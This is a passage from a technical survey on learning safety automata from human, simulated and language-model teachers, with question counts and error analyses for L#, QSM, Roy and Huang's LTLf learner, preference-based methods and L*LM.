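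The standard benchmarks consist of 1,900 tasks based on random automata with 4 to 23 states and two events. For each task, the teacher knew the labels of at most forty random thirty-event traces and their prefixes, and answered "don't care" to everything else. Within the 200-second limit, the new learner solved 1,805 tasks and Moeller and colleagues' older method solved 1,073. Of the 95 tasks with 23 states, the new learner solved 54 and the older method solved 4. The new learner also asked fewer membership and validity queries.

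Finding a small automaton can take a lot of computation and many queries in the worst case. Deciding whether a separating automaton with a given number of states exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Laumen and colleagues' bound on membership queries is exponential, and for four states and four events its exponential factor alone is 2³², or about four billion. Nobody knows whether a polynomial number of membership and validity queries could be enough. When every answer is definite, Laumen and colleagues expect ordinary L# to need far fewer questions than the tolerant learner, so it makes sense to switch to the tolerant learner only when blanks are common.

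As with earlier learners, the final check can also miss mistakes in the automaton. In another experiment, on faults in control software, Laumen and colleagues replaced the validity query with randomised tests. The tests sometimes missed a counterexample, and the learner stopped with an automaton that was too small.

### What "unsure" should mean in a safety rule

A learner of separating automata treats a missing answer as "either verdict is fine", which is sometimes what the person means. In one of Laumen and colleagues' examples, an online store crashes when a customer removes an item from the cart after adding it twice. An automaton that describes this fault exactly needs 20 states, mostly to keep track of logins and other things unrelated to the fault. When the answer was "don't care" for input sequences that the store doesn't allow, the learner found a concise description of the fault.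 In the train example, a missing answer about an alarm signal that arrives without anyone pressing the button could also mean that either verdict is fine.

"I don't know whether this is dangerous" differs from "don't care", and treating the two alike can be hazardous. Imagine a person who is sure that the doors must not open on a moving train, but is unsure about every trace in which the train starts with its doors open. The smallest separating automaton has three states, and it permits "open, start". Forbidding that trace takes a fourth state to record that the doors are open. A learner that prefers small automata therefore permits the trace, despite the person's doubt, because permitting it takes fewer states.

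Treating "unsure" as forbidden avoids this and gives the correct four-state automaton here. It also keeps the specification prefix-closed, because no extension of an unsure trace can be definitely safe.

Recording unsure answers as "unsafe" can make the automaton less useful. Suppose the person is unsure about "start, stop, open" because the event doesn't record which side of the train the platform is on. If the learner records "unsafe", it builds the same automaton as it did from the wrong label, and the doors never open after the first start. A separating learner does no better, because the correct automaton and this one both have four states and fit all the other answers.

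Of the 27 traces the person labels for the train, 23 are safe and four are unsafe. If the person labels each trace once, with a 5% slip rate, the chance of permitting at least one unsafe trace is 19%, and the chance of forbidding at least one safe trace is 69%. If the person labels each trace twice, and any disagreement is treated as "unsure" and therefore forbidden, the chance of at least one wrong permission falls to 1%, but the chance of at least one needless prohibition rises to 91%. Taking the majority of three labels gives 3% and 15%, which seems better for most purposes, unless a wrong permission could be catastrophic.

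The learner can also preserve doubt by building two automata, a strict one that accepts only the definitely safe traces and a lenient one that also accepts the unsure ones. Both are safety automata and can share the same labels. A monitor that runs them side by side allows what both accept, blocks what both reject, and refers the rest to a person. Angluin and colleagues describe a similar idea by Michael Frazier and co-authors, whose "consistently ignorant" teacher is not allowed to say "don't know" when the other answers already imply a verdict. Frazier's learner reproduces all three verdicts and is efficient when a fixed number of automata can represent the teacher's knowledge in this way. The main drawback for our purposes is that both automata need a final check.

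Someone who is unsure about a trace may still know how it relates to others. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) lets the teacher answer "don't know" and also supply facts of the form "if this trace is accepted, so is that one". The teacher they had in mind was a program that proves properties of systems, but people can make such statements too. A person who can't say whether the doors may open at the first station might be certain that the second station is no different, so one later decision would settle both cases.

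## Experiments with a simulated user who answers questions about software scenarios

The bounds on L* describe the worst case, and a realistic specification may need far fewer questions. Dupont and colleagues counted the questions that their algorithm, QSM (query-driven state merging), asked for three software systems. QSM asks only membership queries, and it starts with a few scenarios that the user has already written, whereas L* starts with no information about the target. Damas, Lambeau and colleagues describe the first version of the method in *Generating Annotated Behavior Models from End-User Scenarios*. It came from a project to produce web applications from such scenarios. They argue that end users probably can't add anything more formal, such as a description of the system's state after each event.

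### Merging the states of a scenario tree

L* begins with too few states and splits them. QSM begins with too many and merges them, as follows:

1. The learner arranges the scenarios in a tree, with one state for every beginning of a scenario. At this point it accepts only what the scenarios contain.
2. It picks two states and works out what would happen if they were one. If the merged state has two transitions for the same event, the learner merges their destinations too, and continues until each event leads to only one state.
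3. If the result accepts a trace that the user has called unsafe, the learner drops the merge.
4. Otherwise, it looks for traces that the merge would newly allow. It takes the shortest trace to the earlier of the two states, appends a branch of the tree that follows the later one, and asks the user whether this trace is acceptable.
5. If the user accepts every such trace, the merge stands. If the user rejects one, the learner adds it to the unsafe scenarios and starts again with the larger collection.

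The learner stops when it has no more pairs to try. A tool called ISIS (Interactive State Machine Induction from Scenarios) implements QSM and draws a dashed line between the part of the trace already known to be acceptable and the part in question. The user can move the line down to the first event that goes wrong, so a rejection also identifies the forbidden event. The questions concern the whole system and use the terms of the user's scenarios, whereas those in Mäkinen and Systä's tool concern one component at a time.

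The finished model is a safety automaton in which missing transitions replace the trap state, as in the three-state drawing of the train automaton. Every beginning of an acceptable scenario is also acceptable, so every state in the tree is accepting, and merging these states produces only accepting states. An unsafe scenario in QSM is an acceptable trace followed by one forbidden event, which corresponds to one transition into the trap state.

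QSM also avoids many questions by assuming that missing transitions are forbidden. If no scenario shows an event in a given state, and no merge adds it there, QSM doesn't ask the user about it. This assumption is reasonable only if the scenarios use every transition of the target at least once, a condition that Dupont and colleagues call structural completeness.

Even then, QSM can permit something dangerous. For the door rule, suppose the user supplies the acceptable scenarios "start, stop" and "open, close" and the unsafe scenarios "start, open" and "open, start". The tree has five states. The unsafe scenarios prevent the learner from merging the initial state with the state after "start" or the state after "open", but it can still merge those two with each other. It first asks about "start, close". Closing doors that are already closed is harmless, so the user says "safe" and the learner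 merges them. The tree has no branches after "start, stop" or "open, close", so the learner merges both end states with the initial state without asking anything else.

The resulting automaton has only two safe states. From the first, the train may start or open its doors, and either event leads to the second. From the second, it may stop or close its doors, and either event leads back to the first. This automaton agrees with all five labelled traces, but it permits "start, close, open", which opens the doors of a moving train. The user made no mistake, but the learner tested only one of the infinitely many traces that the merge allowed.

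### Trying the best-supported merge first

The original version of QSM tries merging states in order of the length of the traces that lead to them. This order comes from RPNI, an older algorithm that learns from labelled traces without asking questions. It works well when the scenarios contain enough evidence to rule out every wrong merge. With only a few scenarios, QSM proposes many wrong merges, which the user has to reject one by one.

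Kevin Lang and two co-authors had developed a better order for merging states, called blue-fringe, also for learning without questions. Red states are those the learner has decided to keep separate, and blue states are one event beyond them, much like the basis and frontier in L#. The learner tries out every merge of a red state with a blue one before it asks the user anything. If a blue state can't merge with any red state, the learner makes it red without asking a question. Otherwise, the learner scores each possible merge by how many states with the same label would coincide and proposes the one with the highest score, so the user mostly confirms good guesses.

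On the small train system with the alarm button, the original order took 20 questions, and the user had to reject 17 of them. Blue-fringe took three questions, and the user had to reject one.

The learner can also refuse merges with low scores. *Synthesizing Multi-View Models of Software Systems* (Lambeau, 2011) uses a setting in its case studies that allows two states to merge only if they have at least one next event in common. This would prevent the dangerous merge in the door example, because the state after "start" and the state after "open" share no next event. But it would also prevent the two correct merges, since nothing follows "start, stop" or "open, close" in the scenarios. A cautious setting therefore needs longer scenarios, because with these the learner would return the original tree, which doesn't allow the train to start a second time.

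### Ruling out merges with domain knowledge

A user or analyst may know facts about the system that show two states to be different. QSM can use three kinds of such knowledge:

- A fluent is a fact that some events make true and others make false. "Doors closed" is true at first, becomes false after open and true again after close. The learner works out its value at every state in the tree and never merges two states with different values.
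- A known component is an existing part of the system whose state machine is available, such as an alarm sensor that sends a signal to the controller after a passenger presses the button. The learner runs this machine alongside the tree and merges two states only if the component is in the same state in both.
- A goal or physical law is a rule such as "the doors stay closed while the train is moving" or "a train at high speed is moving". A program turns the rule into an automaton with an error state, and the learner uses it in the same way as a known component.

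In the door example, the fluent "doors closed" is enough to prevent the dangerous merge, because the doors are closed after "start" but not after "open". The learner then makes only the two correct merges, asks no questions, and returns an automaton with the right three safe states. This automaton is still stricter than the door rule, because it has only four of the ten safe transitions and forbids harmless commands such as a second stop.

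Goals save fewer questions than they seem to when the purpose is to learn a safety rule. The automaton for "the doors stay closed while the train is moving" is essentially the four-state automaton that L* needed 27 labels to find, so a user who can state this goal precisely has already given the learner the rule about the doors. Goals are more useful for QSM's purpose of learning a fuller model of how the system should behave, including what the controller does after an alarm. Lambeau describes the scenarios as a lower limit on this behaviour and the goals as an upper limit, with the model between them.

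### Question counts for three systems

Dupont and colleagues tested QSM on a mine pump, a larger version of the train system, and a telephone system that connects a caller to a callee. The mine pump has to remove water, but it must not run when the methane level is critical, because running it could cause an explosion. A program with access to the target model answered all the questions in place of a user.

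| | Mine pump | Train | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| States, without the trap | 10 | 17 | 23 |
| Transitions, without those to the trap | 13 | 23 | 33 |
| Initial scenarios | 3 acceptable | 3 acceptable | 6 acceptable, 4 unsafe |
| Average events per scenario | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Questions in the original order | 31 | 87 | 177 |
| Questions with blue-fringe | 5 | 10 | 23 |
| Questions with blue-fringe and all domain knowledge | 1 | 5 | 10 |

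The better merge order, blue-fringe, avoided most of the questions and improved the models. QSM found all three targets with blue-fringe, but in the original order it returned wrong models for the mine pump and the phone, even after 177 questions about the phone. At twenty seconds a question, a person would need about eight minutes to answer the phone questions with blue-fringe and an hour without it. The real difference may be smaller or larger, because QSM's questions can be as long as the scenarios and probably take longer to read than L*'s short traces.

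Fluents provided nearly all the savings from domain knowledge. Fluents alone, without goals or known components, reduced the number of questions to one for the mine pump, five for the train and eleven for the phone. But somebody has to write them. The phone needed only three fluents to save twelve questions, while the train needed five to save five, which hardly seems worth the effort for that purpose alone.

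Domain knowledge also can't remove the questions that the user answers with "safe", because it only rules out wrong merges and the user still has to confirm the right ones. In the train system, five of the ten questions were of this kind, and all five remained when every fluent and goal was included. Lambeau considers this the most important problem with QSM for large systems, because the learner asks such questions even when the scenarios alone would have led it to the right model. He suggests letting the user stop the questions early and inspect the model instead. That would be a form of equivalence query, which is difficult for a person to answer.

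Lambeau's thesis gives a less favourable result for the phone. It lists the same system and number of scenarios, but the learner, using blue-fringe without domain knowledge, asked 24 questions and returned a wrong model. Adding a single goal or two fluents corrected it. For the mine pump and the train, the thesis has the same blue-fringe counts as the earlier paper. It is therefore doubtful that about two dozen questions are enough for the phone system without further help.

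### Where the initial scenarios came from

These counts leave out the work of preparing the scenarios. The researchers started with scenarios that a user would typically provide, ran the tool, answered its questions, checked the resulting models and added missing scenarios. They wanted a collection rich enough for at least one version of the method to find the target, and they started counting questions only in the runs after this preparation.

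The train's three scenarios contain about 27 events in total and cover all 23 transitions. An ordinary user who doesn't know the system's model is unlikely to cover every transition with so few events.

Lambeau describes a session with the mine pump in which much of the work happened outside the questions. He began with two scenarios, one about the water level and one about methane. QSM asked one question, whether the controller, after switching the pump off because of methane, may switch it on when the water becomes high again. The answer was no, since the methane was still critical. The model remained incomplete, however, because neither scenario showed the methane becoming critical while the water was low.

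He noticed this gap when another part of the tool proposed a general rule for him to check, that the water is always high or the methane is not critical. He rejected the rule and added a scenario as a counterexample. QSM ran again and generated no questions. He then inspected the controller's state machine by hand and found one more missing transition, which he fixed by extending the new scenario.

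So a person still had to look at a whole automaton and notice what was missing. The questions in QSM test whether a merge allows too much. They rarely reveal that an event is possible in a situation where nobody has mentioned it, and such omissions lead to needless prohibitions. Unsafe permissions come from wrong merges that the questions happen to miss.

### Comparison with the bound for L*

The counts look small next to the worst-case bound for L*. The following table gives the main term of the bound for Rivest and Schapire's version, counting the trap as a state and omitting the logarithmic term for counterexamples. It also gives the number of pairs of a safe state and an event, all of which L*-style learners have to try.

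| | Mine pump | Train | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| QSM with blue-fringe, no domain knowledge | 5 | 10 | 23 |
| Every event in every safe state | 80 | 221 | 368 |
| Worst-case bound for L* | 1,089 | 4,536 | 9,792 |

However, the top and bottom rows aren't directly comparable, because the top row contains measurements and the bottom row an upper limit that L* may not reach in practice. The middle row is a fairer comparison, and it shows that most of QSM's advantage comes from what it assumes about transitions missing from the scenarios. In the phone system, only 33 of the 368 combinations are safe transitions. L* has to find out that the other 335 lead to the trap, while QSM assumes it because no scenario contains them. If the scenarios had left out a safe transition, L* would still have asked about it, but QSM might never have done so.

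L* identifies the target exactly if every answer is correct, whereas QSM guarantees only that its model agrees with the scenarios and the answers. QSM is guaranteed to find the target if the scenarios include what Dupont and colleagues call a characteristic sample. This sample must exercise every transition and, for any two states the learner might wrongly merge, contain a continuation that is safe from one and unsafe from the other. Its size can grow with the number of events times the square of the number of states, as does the main term of the bound for L*. QSM may therefore need about as many labelled traces as L* to guarantee that it finds the target. It needs fewer when a small part of the characteristic sample is enough, as was often the case in the experiments.

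### Larger random targets

Dupont and colleagues also tested QSM on randomly generated automata with about 20, 50, 100 and 200 states. They used ten automata of each size and five sets of training traces per automaton. A program again answered the questions. They measured accuracy as the proportion of new traces that the learned model classified correctly. Roughly half of the new traces were acceptable, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

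For automata with 200 states, the full training sample had up to 20,000 labelled traces. With 3% of the sample (about 600 traces), blue-fringe without questions reached an accuracy of 67%, and QSM with blue-fringe reached 95%. At the other sizes, QSM was also more accurate than the corresponding method without questions when training traces were scarce.

This is good evidence that well-chosen questions help, but QSM received more labels than its competitor, because it got the answers in addition to the 600 traces. In Lambeau's charts of the number of questions, the scale ends at 10 for targets with 20 states and at 2,000 for targets with 200, so for the largest targets the questions may have outnumbered the initial traces. Even 600 traces would take a person more than three hours to label. At 95% accuracy, one test trace in twenty also gets the wrong verdict.

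The random automata had only two events each. Lambeau concedes that this is not credible for software models, which commonly have thirty or more. More events mean more transitions for the scenarios to cover, so the results may not carry over to larger alphabets.

### Telling the learner which situations are the same

Lambeau's thesis also tests a type of information that L* has no query for. A user may recognise that two moments in different scenarios are the same situation. For example, a train is back in its initial state after its doors have opened and closed. His algorithm ASM, which is related to QSM but asks no questions, starts from these identifications and then merges further states.

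He tried it on a train system with 19 states and 10 events, using nine acceptable and five unsafe scenarios. A program supplied the identifications, starting with those a user would probably find easily. Without any identifications, the accuracy was 55%. It rose to 71% with 3% of all pairs of matching states, 88% with 10%, and 90% with 15%. Blue-fringe reached 83% without such help.

People may find it easier to say "this is the same situation as before" than to label a long trace, and one such statement can determine many labels. But the experiment didn't test whether people can do this reliably. A wrong identification could be as harmful as the wrong merge in the door example, because the learner would treat everything permitted in one situation as permitted in the other. Lambeau's version of ASM also didn't ask questions, so he couldn't measure how many questions the identifications would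 save.

Researchers who learn models from records of running programs, called traces, face a similar shortage of data. In *Inferring Finite-State Models with Temporal Constraints*, Walkinshaw and Bogdanov (2012) note that these methods often need a very large number of traces to be accurate. They add constraints on the order of events, which serve much the same purpose as the goals in QSM.

### A user who never makes mistakes

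The program that answered the questions knew the target and never made an error. Lambeau calls this a strong assumption, especially when a person replaces the program. Dupont and colleagues leave open how well QSM would work with wrong answers.

If the user wrongly accepts a trace, the learner carries out a merge it should have dropped, and later merges build on it. If the user wrongly rejects a trace, the learner keeps two equivalent states apart, so the model has an unnecessary state and forbids a safe behavior. QSM does not ask the same question again, so it cannot detect a wrong answer unless another scenario contradicts it.

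Asking fewer questions makes such errors less likely. At a slip rate of 5%, a person would answer all 23 of the phone questions correctly about 31% of the time. For the 177 questions in the original order, the chance is about one in 9,000. But each answer in QSM can decide a merge that affects many traces, so an error may do more damage than one in L*'s table, though the experiments don't measure this.

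Domain knowledge can help catch wrong answers. If the user accepts a trace that violates a stated goal, a program can detect the conflict and ask whether the answer or the goal is wrong. When the user can't judge a trace, Lambeau suggests letting them answer "don't know" or postpone the question until they know more about the system. In the version of QSM he tested, the user has to accept or reject each trace before the learner can continue.

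## Experiments with simulated teachers on preferences, distinguishing traces and language models

QSM finds its questions by trying to merge states. A more direct method takes two complete specifications that both fit the answers so far, finds a trace on which they disagree, and asks the person about that trace. Either answer rules out one of the specifications. Roy and Huang base their whole learner on such distinguishing traces. Other researchers ask the teacher which of two traces is better, and since 2024 several have let a language model answer for the person. The teacher in all these experiments is again a program.

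### Choosing a trace on which two candidates disagree

Roy and Huang's specifications are formulas of LTLf, a temporal logic for finite traces. Besides "and", "or", "not" and "implies", a formula can contain F ("now or at some later step"), G ("now and at every later step"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). For example, G ¬send forbids sending a message at any step. A formula's size is its number of events and operators, counting a negated event as one, so G ¬send has size 2.

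The learner works as follows:

1. The teacher labels ten random traces.
2. The learner generates all formulas up to a certain size, smallest first, and keeps those that agree with every label. The smallest becomes the hypothesis.
3. The learner picks a rival from the remaining formulas and searches for a trace that satisfies only one of the two. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the rival without asking anything.
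4. Otherwise, the teacher labels the trace, and the learner discards every formula that disagrees with the label. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.
5. Once all the remaining formulas are equivalent to the hypothesis, the learner stops. It can then test the hypothesis on fresh random traces.

In Roy and Huang's example, a service robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next. At one point, the hypothesis requires only that a delivery follows every pickup, while the rival also forbids a second pickup in between. The learner shows the user the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver", which the user rejects without having to read either formula. The rival, which happens to be the target, therefore becomes the new hypothesis.

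The questions also tend to be short. With three events, the learner first checks all traces of up to four steps, and most comparisons end there. When the environment is known, the learner asks only about traces that can occur, which avoids confusing cases such as the alarm signal arriving when nobody has pressed the button.

Roy and Huang prove that the learner always finds a formula equivalent to the target if the target is among the formulas searched and the program can find a distinguishing trace for any two formulas that differ in meaning. If the searched formulas have N different meanings, the learner needs at most N − 1 questions after the initial traces. Each question eliminates at least one meaning, and correct answers never eliminate the target's, so the last meaning left must be the target's.

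This bound doesn't improve on the worst case for membership queries. For the machine with the dangerous six-command sequence, N is 4,096, so the limit is still 4,095 questions. Distinguishing traces help when a typical label eliminates many candidates, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

### Question counts for 36 formulas

Roy and Huang ran variants of their learner 5,540 times on 36 target formulas. Twenty targets used three events in any order or combination. The other 16 described tasks in the same four simulated environments as their sampled tests.

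When the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival, it found all 36 targets. Including the initial ten labels, it needed 16.2 on average without an environment and 12.5 in the environments. The average rose with the size of the target, from 10.6 labels for size 2 to 20.9 for size 7, where the highest count in any run was 32.

At twenty seconds a label, a person would need about five minutes to give 16 labels. The learner started with up to 5.1 million formulas. If they all had different meanings and were equally likely, any method would need at least about 22 yes-or-no answers on average to identify the right one. Many of the formulas are equivalent, though, and the learner tries small ones first, which helps when the target is small.

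The advantage over L* is smaller than it appears from these figures. For example, the automaton for the rule "after a, b must never happen again" has two safe states, and three events that can coincide give eight possible inputs at each step. An L*-style learner has to try each input in each safe state, which takes at least 16 labels. Roy and Huang's learner averaged 18.6 labels on targets of size 6, the size of a formula for this rule. The main gain for a human teacher is not having to answer equivalence queries.

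The sampled check can still take far more work than the learning. The 300 labels needed to limit the error to 1% with 95% confidence take an hour and forty minutes. The theorem makes this check unnecessary if the target is certain to be among the searched formulas, but nobody can be certain of that when the target is a person's intention. In the experiments, the researchers set the size limit one above the size of the target, so the learner had information about the answer that a real user couldn't provide. Roy and Huang list this among the limitations they want to remove.

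### From formulas to safety automata

A program can translate any LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton that accepts the same traces, but some automata have no equivalent formula. For example, a safety automaton with three states can express the rule that doors may open only after an even number of stops. No LTLf formula can, because LTLf cannot express whether an unbounded count is even or odd. Such rules are rare in practice, so the restriction to formulas seems mild.

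The choice of targets matters more, because only two of the 36 define safety automata. A formula defines one only if the traces that satisfy it form a prefix-closed set. The two that qualify are G a, which requires an event at every step, and G ¬n, which forbids the office robot from ever stepping on a plant. Each corresponds to an automaton with one safe state and a trap, so neither tests whether the learner can find a rule that depends on what happened earlier.

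Three other targets are almost safety properties. For instance, G(a → X b) requires b immediately after every a. The trace "a" violates it because X requires a next step, but adding b would make the trace satisfy it. If X were satisfied whenever the trace had ended, all three would be safety properties. Most of the other targets require something to happen eventually, such as reaching a goal. The low question counts are therefore only indirect evidence about safety rules.

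The train's door rule would also be a large target. One way to write its first half, that the doors stay closed after a start until the next stop, is

G(start → ((¬open U stop) ∨ G ¬open)).

This formula has size 9. The second half, that the train doesn't start with open doors, has the same form, and joining the two gives a formula of size 19. The largest targets in the experiments had size 7. With a size limit of 9, one run generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory, so a search up to size 19 is infeasible.

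Several monitors can run side by side, so a person could teach the two halves separately. But while teaching the first half, they would have to call "open, start" safe, which is an odd thing to ask of someone who knows it is dangerous.

### Stopping early and using hints

The learner compares its hypothesis with every rival, but it doesn't need to ask the person anything when the two formulas are equivalent. In the environments tested, it removed about 300 equivalent rivals per run this way. Roy and Huang also tried a shortcut in which the learner compared the hypothesis with only three rivals at a time and stopped if none of the three led to a question. The shortcut produced wrong formulas that their random tests often missed.

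The order in which the learner tried the rivals then made a large difference. When it started with those most similar to the hypothesis, it found the target in only 64 of 100 runs without an environment, because the most similar rivals were often the same formula written differently. When it preferred traces that split the remaining candidates evenly, it succeeded in all 100. In the environments, even this order succeeded in only 64 of 80 runs. Comparing all the rivals fixed every failure and took at most about four extra labels on average, so comparing only some of them doesn't seem worthwhile for a safety rule.

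The learner can also ask for hints in ordinary language, first about the kind of problem and then about a specific requirement, such as "a delivery must follow every pickup". In the experiments, the simulated teacher selected these hints from the target, and the researchers assumed that the hints were translated correctly into logic.

When the learner first searched only formulas of the type the hint suggested, correct hints reduced the number of labels by 10% without an environment (16.2 to 14.6) and by 16% with one (12.5 to 10.5). Incorrect hints used this way reduced successful runs from 100 to 74 without an environment and from 80 to 43 with one. The learner widened its search only if no formula of the suggested type fitted the labels, and often a wrong formula of that type did.

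When hints only changed the order in which the learner compared candidate automata, incorrect hints did no harm, but correct ones saved almost no labels. For a safety rule, saving two labels is a poor reason to risk excluding the right answer. A stated requirement is probably more useful as a check on the finished automaton.

### Which of two traces is better

Some researchers suspect that people find it easier to compare two traces than to judge one. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023) let the learner ask for either a label for one trace or a preference between two. When asked for a preference, the teacher can prefer one trace, call the two equal, or say that they can't be compared.

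Shah and colleagues connect preferences with labels by assuming that the teacher never prefers an unacceptable trace to an acceptable one. A preference for trace y over trace x then rules out only the case where x is acceptable and y is not. "Equal" means that both traces have the same label, and "can't be compared" provides no information.

For example, a person who compares "start, stop, open" with "open, start" will prefer the first. This preference refutes the crude train hypothesis, which forbids the first trace and permits the second. It doesn't refute the second L* hypothesis, which permits both. But if the person says that "start, open" and "open, start" are equally bad, that refutes the second L* hypothesis too, because it forbids "start, open" and permits "open, start".

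Preferences alone cannot identify a safety automaton. An automaton that permits everything and one that forbids everything are both consistent with any set of preferences, so the learner also needs some labels to find where acceptable behaviour ends. If the learner already had 1,000 traces ranked from worst to best, it could find this point by binary search with about ten labels, but ranking the traces could take more than 8,500 comparisons.

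Shah and colleagues' learner generates candidate automata that fit the answers so far, then looks for a label question and a comparison question that would each eliminate as many candidates as possible. It chooses between the two by weighing expected progress against a penalty the researchers set for each type of question, and it learns from experience which type makes more progress. In one experiment, a robot had to learn to dry off between entering water and recharging, and a program answered the questions according to a random preference order. The learner asked for about two extra comparisons for each label it avoided.

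This exchange rate was much worse for another safety rule, "never more than k zeros in a row". The following table gives the average number of questions when a label cost as much as one comparison and when it cost as much as eight:

| States, with the trap | Equal price: labels / comparisons | Label eight times dearer: labels / comparisons | Extra comparisons per label saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3 / 3.1 | 5.1 / 34.1 | 14 |
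| 4 | 12.5 / 10.5 | 6.8 / 84.3 | 13 |
| 5 | 23.3 / 14.3 | 17.9 / 147.2 | 25 |
| 6 | 32.4 / 34.6 | 23.6 / 218.6 | 21 |

A comparison requires reading two traces, so it seems unlikely to take a person less than a tenth of the time of a label. The better argument for comparisons is accuracy. Shah and colleagues cite three studies that found people more reliable at comparing, but two of them tested comparisons against rating scales, not yes-or-no labels.

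Comparisons can help by exposing mistakes. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one answer must be wrong, and the same is true if they prefer a trace they have called unsafe to one they have called safe. Shah and colleagues' learner detects such conflicts and either drops the answers involved or asks the user to correct them, but wrong answers that don't contradict each other remain. In a test with randomly flipped answers, the learner needed more questions as the error rate rose.

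The assumption about preferences may also fail when the teacher makes no mistakes. A passenger might prefer a train that leaves with its doors open and arrives on time over one that never leaves the platform. The question should therefore be which trace breaks the rule less badly.

### Sorting traces instead of labelling them

Shah and colleagues' learner still relies on equivalence queries, and so does REMAP, the algorithm in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*. REMAP is a version of L* that replaces all membership queries with comparisons. Its observation table contains variables where L* has verdicts. The learner sorts traces by asking the teacher to compare them, and it assigns the same variable to traces the teacher calls equal. Once the table is closed and consistent, it determines the hypothesis's states and transitions, but not necessarily which states accept.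 A constraint solver then finds verdicts that fit the comparisons, and the learner submits the resulting automaton as an equivalence query.

A wrong hypothesis may have the right states but the wrong verdicts, so the teacher has to return the correct verdict along with the counterexample. For an automaton with n states and two verdicts, REMAP needs at most n + 1 equivalence queries, one more than L*. The number of comparisons is polynomial in n and the length of the longest counterexample. In tests on 14 tasks from two simulated worlds, the number of comparisons grew roughly as 0.21 × N × ln N, where N is the number of traces in the table. At 1,000 traces, this trend gives about 1,460 comparisons, while L* needs 1,000 labels.

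REMAP also places tighter requirements on preferences than Shah and colleagues do. The teacher must call two traces equal whenever their verdicts agree, so someone who prefers a smooth safe journey to a bumpy safe one would mislead the learner. With only two verdicts, a strict preference means that the better trace is safe and the worse one unsafe, so the person is in effect labelling both traces, which defeats the purpose of asking for a comparison. REMAP makes more sense for graded outcomes. The paper mentions the scale "safe, risky, dangerous, fatal", which could help an engineer who wants to treat nuisances and accidents differently.

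When random samples replaced the exact equivalence query, which a program had answered, the proportion of correct results rose towards 100% as the samples got larger. But someone has to label every sampled trace correctly, so this variant again requires the labels that the comparisons were meant to replace. The teacher in these experiments was always consistent, and the paper leaves inconsistent preferences to future work.

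Both papers date from 2023. Two of Shah's co-authors, Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and Sanjit Seshia, soon afterwards combined distinguishing traces with another source of answers.

### A language model as the teacher

In *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024), the person describes a task in a short text and demonstrates it, and a language model answers the membership queries. In the task, a robot on a grid had to avoid lava, eventually reach a charging tile, and dry off before charging if it had been in water. The model, Mixtral, received questions of the form "Is red, blue a positive example?", where each colour stands for a type of tile. It could reason in writing, but the program forced it to finish with "yes", "no" or "unsure".

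Language models, like people, seem to have difficulty with whole automata. When the researchers asked for one directly, its structure seemed random, whereas single traces worked much better.

The experiment compared L* with a learner that finds two small automata consistent with the labels so far and asks about a trace that distinguishes them. This learner did at least as well as L* in every setting. L* asks many questions that make little difference to the result, and the language model can answer each one wrongly. Allowing the model to answer "unsure" also helped, especially with L*. Without that option, the model often wrote that it was unsure and then gave a definite answer. The distinguishing learner moved on after an "unsure", while L* had to record it as "no".

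Even when the text stated all three rules, the learner needed five to fifteen rounds of evidence from the demonstrations to find a good automaton. In each round, it looked for labels that would make the demonstrated behaviour less surprising. For example, if a wet robot detoured over a drying tile, the direct route to the charger was probably forbidden. The learner could also recover the drying rule this way in runs where the text left it out.

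Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues don't report how often individual answers were wrong. In the one conversation they print, all seven answers are correct, but Mixtral checks only one rule each time. For example, it accepts a trace because it contains a charging tile, without checking whether the robot is wet. It would then also accept a trace in which a wet robot drives straight to the charger. Mixtral dates from 2023, and current models are much less likely to make this mistake, so the experiment is better evidence about the choice of questions than about how accurate a language model can be.

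The learner could request up to 32 answers per round. For all 32 to be right with 90% probability, the error rate could be no more than about 0.3%. In *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning*, Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2024) therefore assume a "probabilistic minimally adequate teacher" that makes persistent random errors in its answers to membership queries.

In a successor paper of 2026, Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez, in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, present a learner called CAPAL for this kind of teacher. They assume that the counterexamples are always valid, as in the theorem on lying teachers. This leaves open who provides the counterexamples, and later systems have given different answers:

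- *CEDAR* (2026) uses CAPAL to turn an instruction into an automaton that guides a robot or other embodied agent. A language model answers the membership queries, and the system reconciles conflicting answers in a shared record. It then follows the automaton in the environment. If the automaton considers the task complete but the environment doesn't, the trace becomes a counterexample. If no route to an accepting state works, the failed trace does.
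- *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) uses a small language model to learn which category a request belongs to, such as arithmetic. Here the counterexamples come from data with known labels. The finished automaton sorts a request in less than 0.05 milliseconds without calling the model.

Neither trial runs nor labelled data would be a sufficient source of counterexamples for a safety rule. The most important counterexample in a trial run would be an accident, and labelled data shows that a rule allows unsafe behaviour only if the data contains a trace of that behaviour.

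*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) reverses the roles, so that a language model proposes the specification and an exact teacher returns counterexamples. If a person were that teacher, they would again have to answer equivalence queries.

In L*LM and CEDAR, the language model does all the labelling, and the person describes the task. This removes the limit on the number of questions. A language model could quickly supply even the roughly 1,500 test labels for the rule with ten states and twenty events. However, if 1% of its labels were wrong, about 15 would contradict even a correct hypothesis, and L* would treat each as a counterexample.

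It would be more cautious to let the language model answer only the questions that the text clearly settles and pass the rest to the person. The "unsure" option in L*LM could identify which questions to pass on, although the learner there drops them instead. The person should probably also review a sample of the traces the model labels safe, because mistakes in those labels can lead the learned automaton to permit unsafe behavior.

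### What a simulated teacher leaves out

Simulated teachers are useful for comparing algorithms. At a dozen labels per run, Roy and Huang's 5,540 runs would have taken people about 370 hours. Because the target is stored in the program, researchers can check whether each result is exactly right, which is impossible when a person has never written the target down. If one learner needs fewer questions than another with a simulated teacher, it will probably also need fewer with a careful person who knows exactly what they want.

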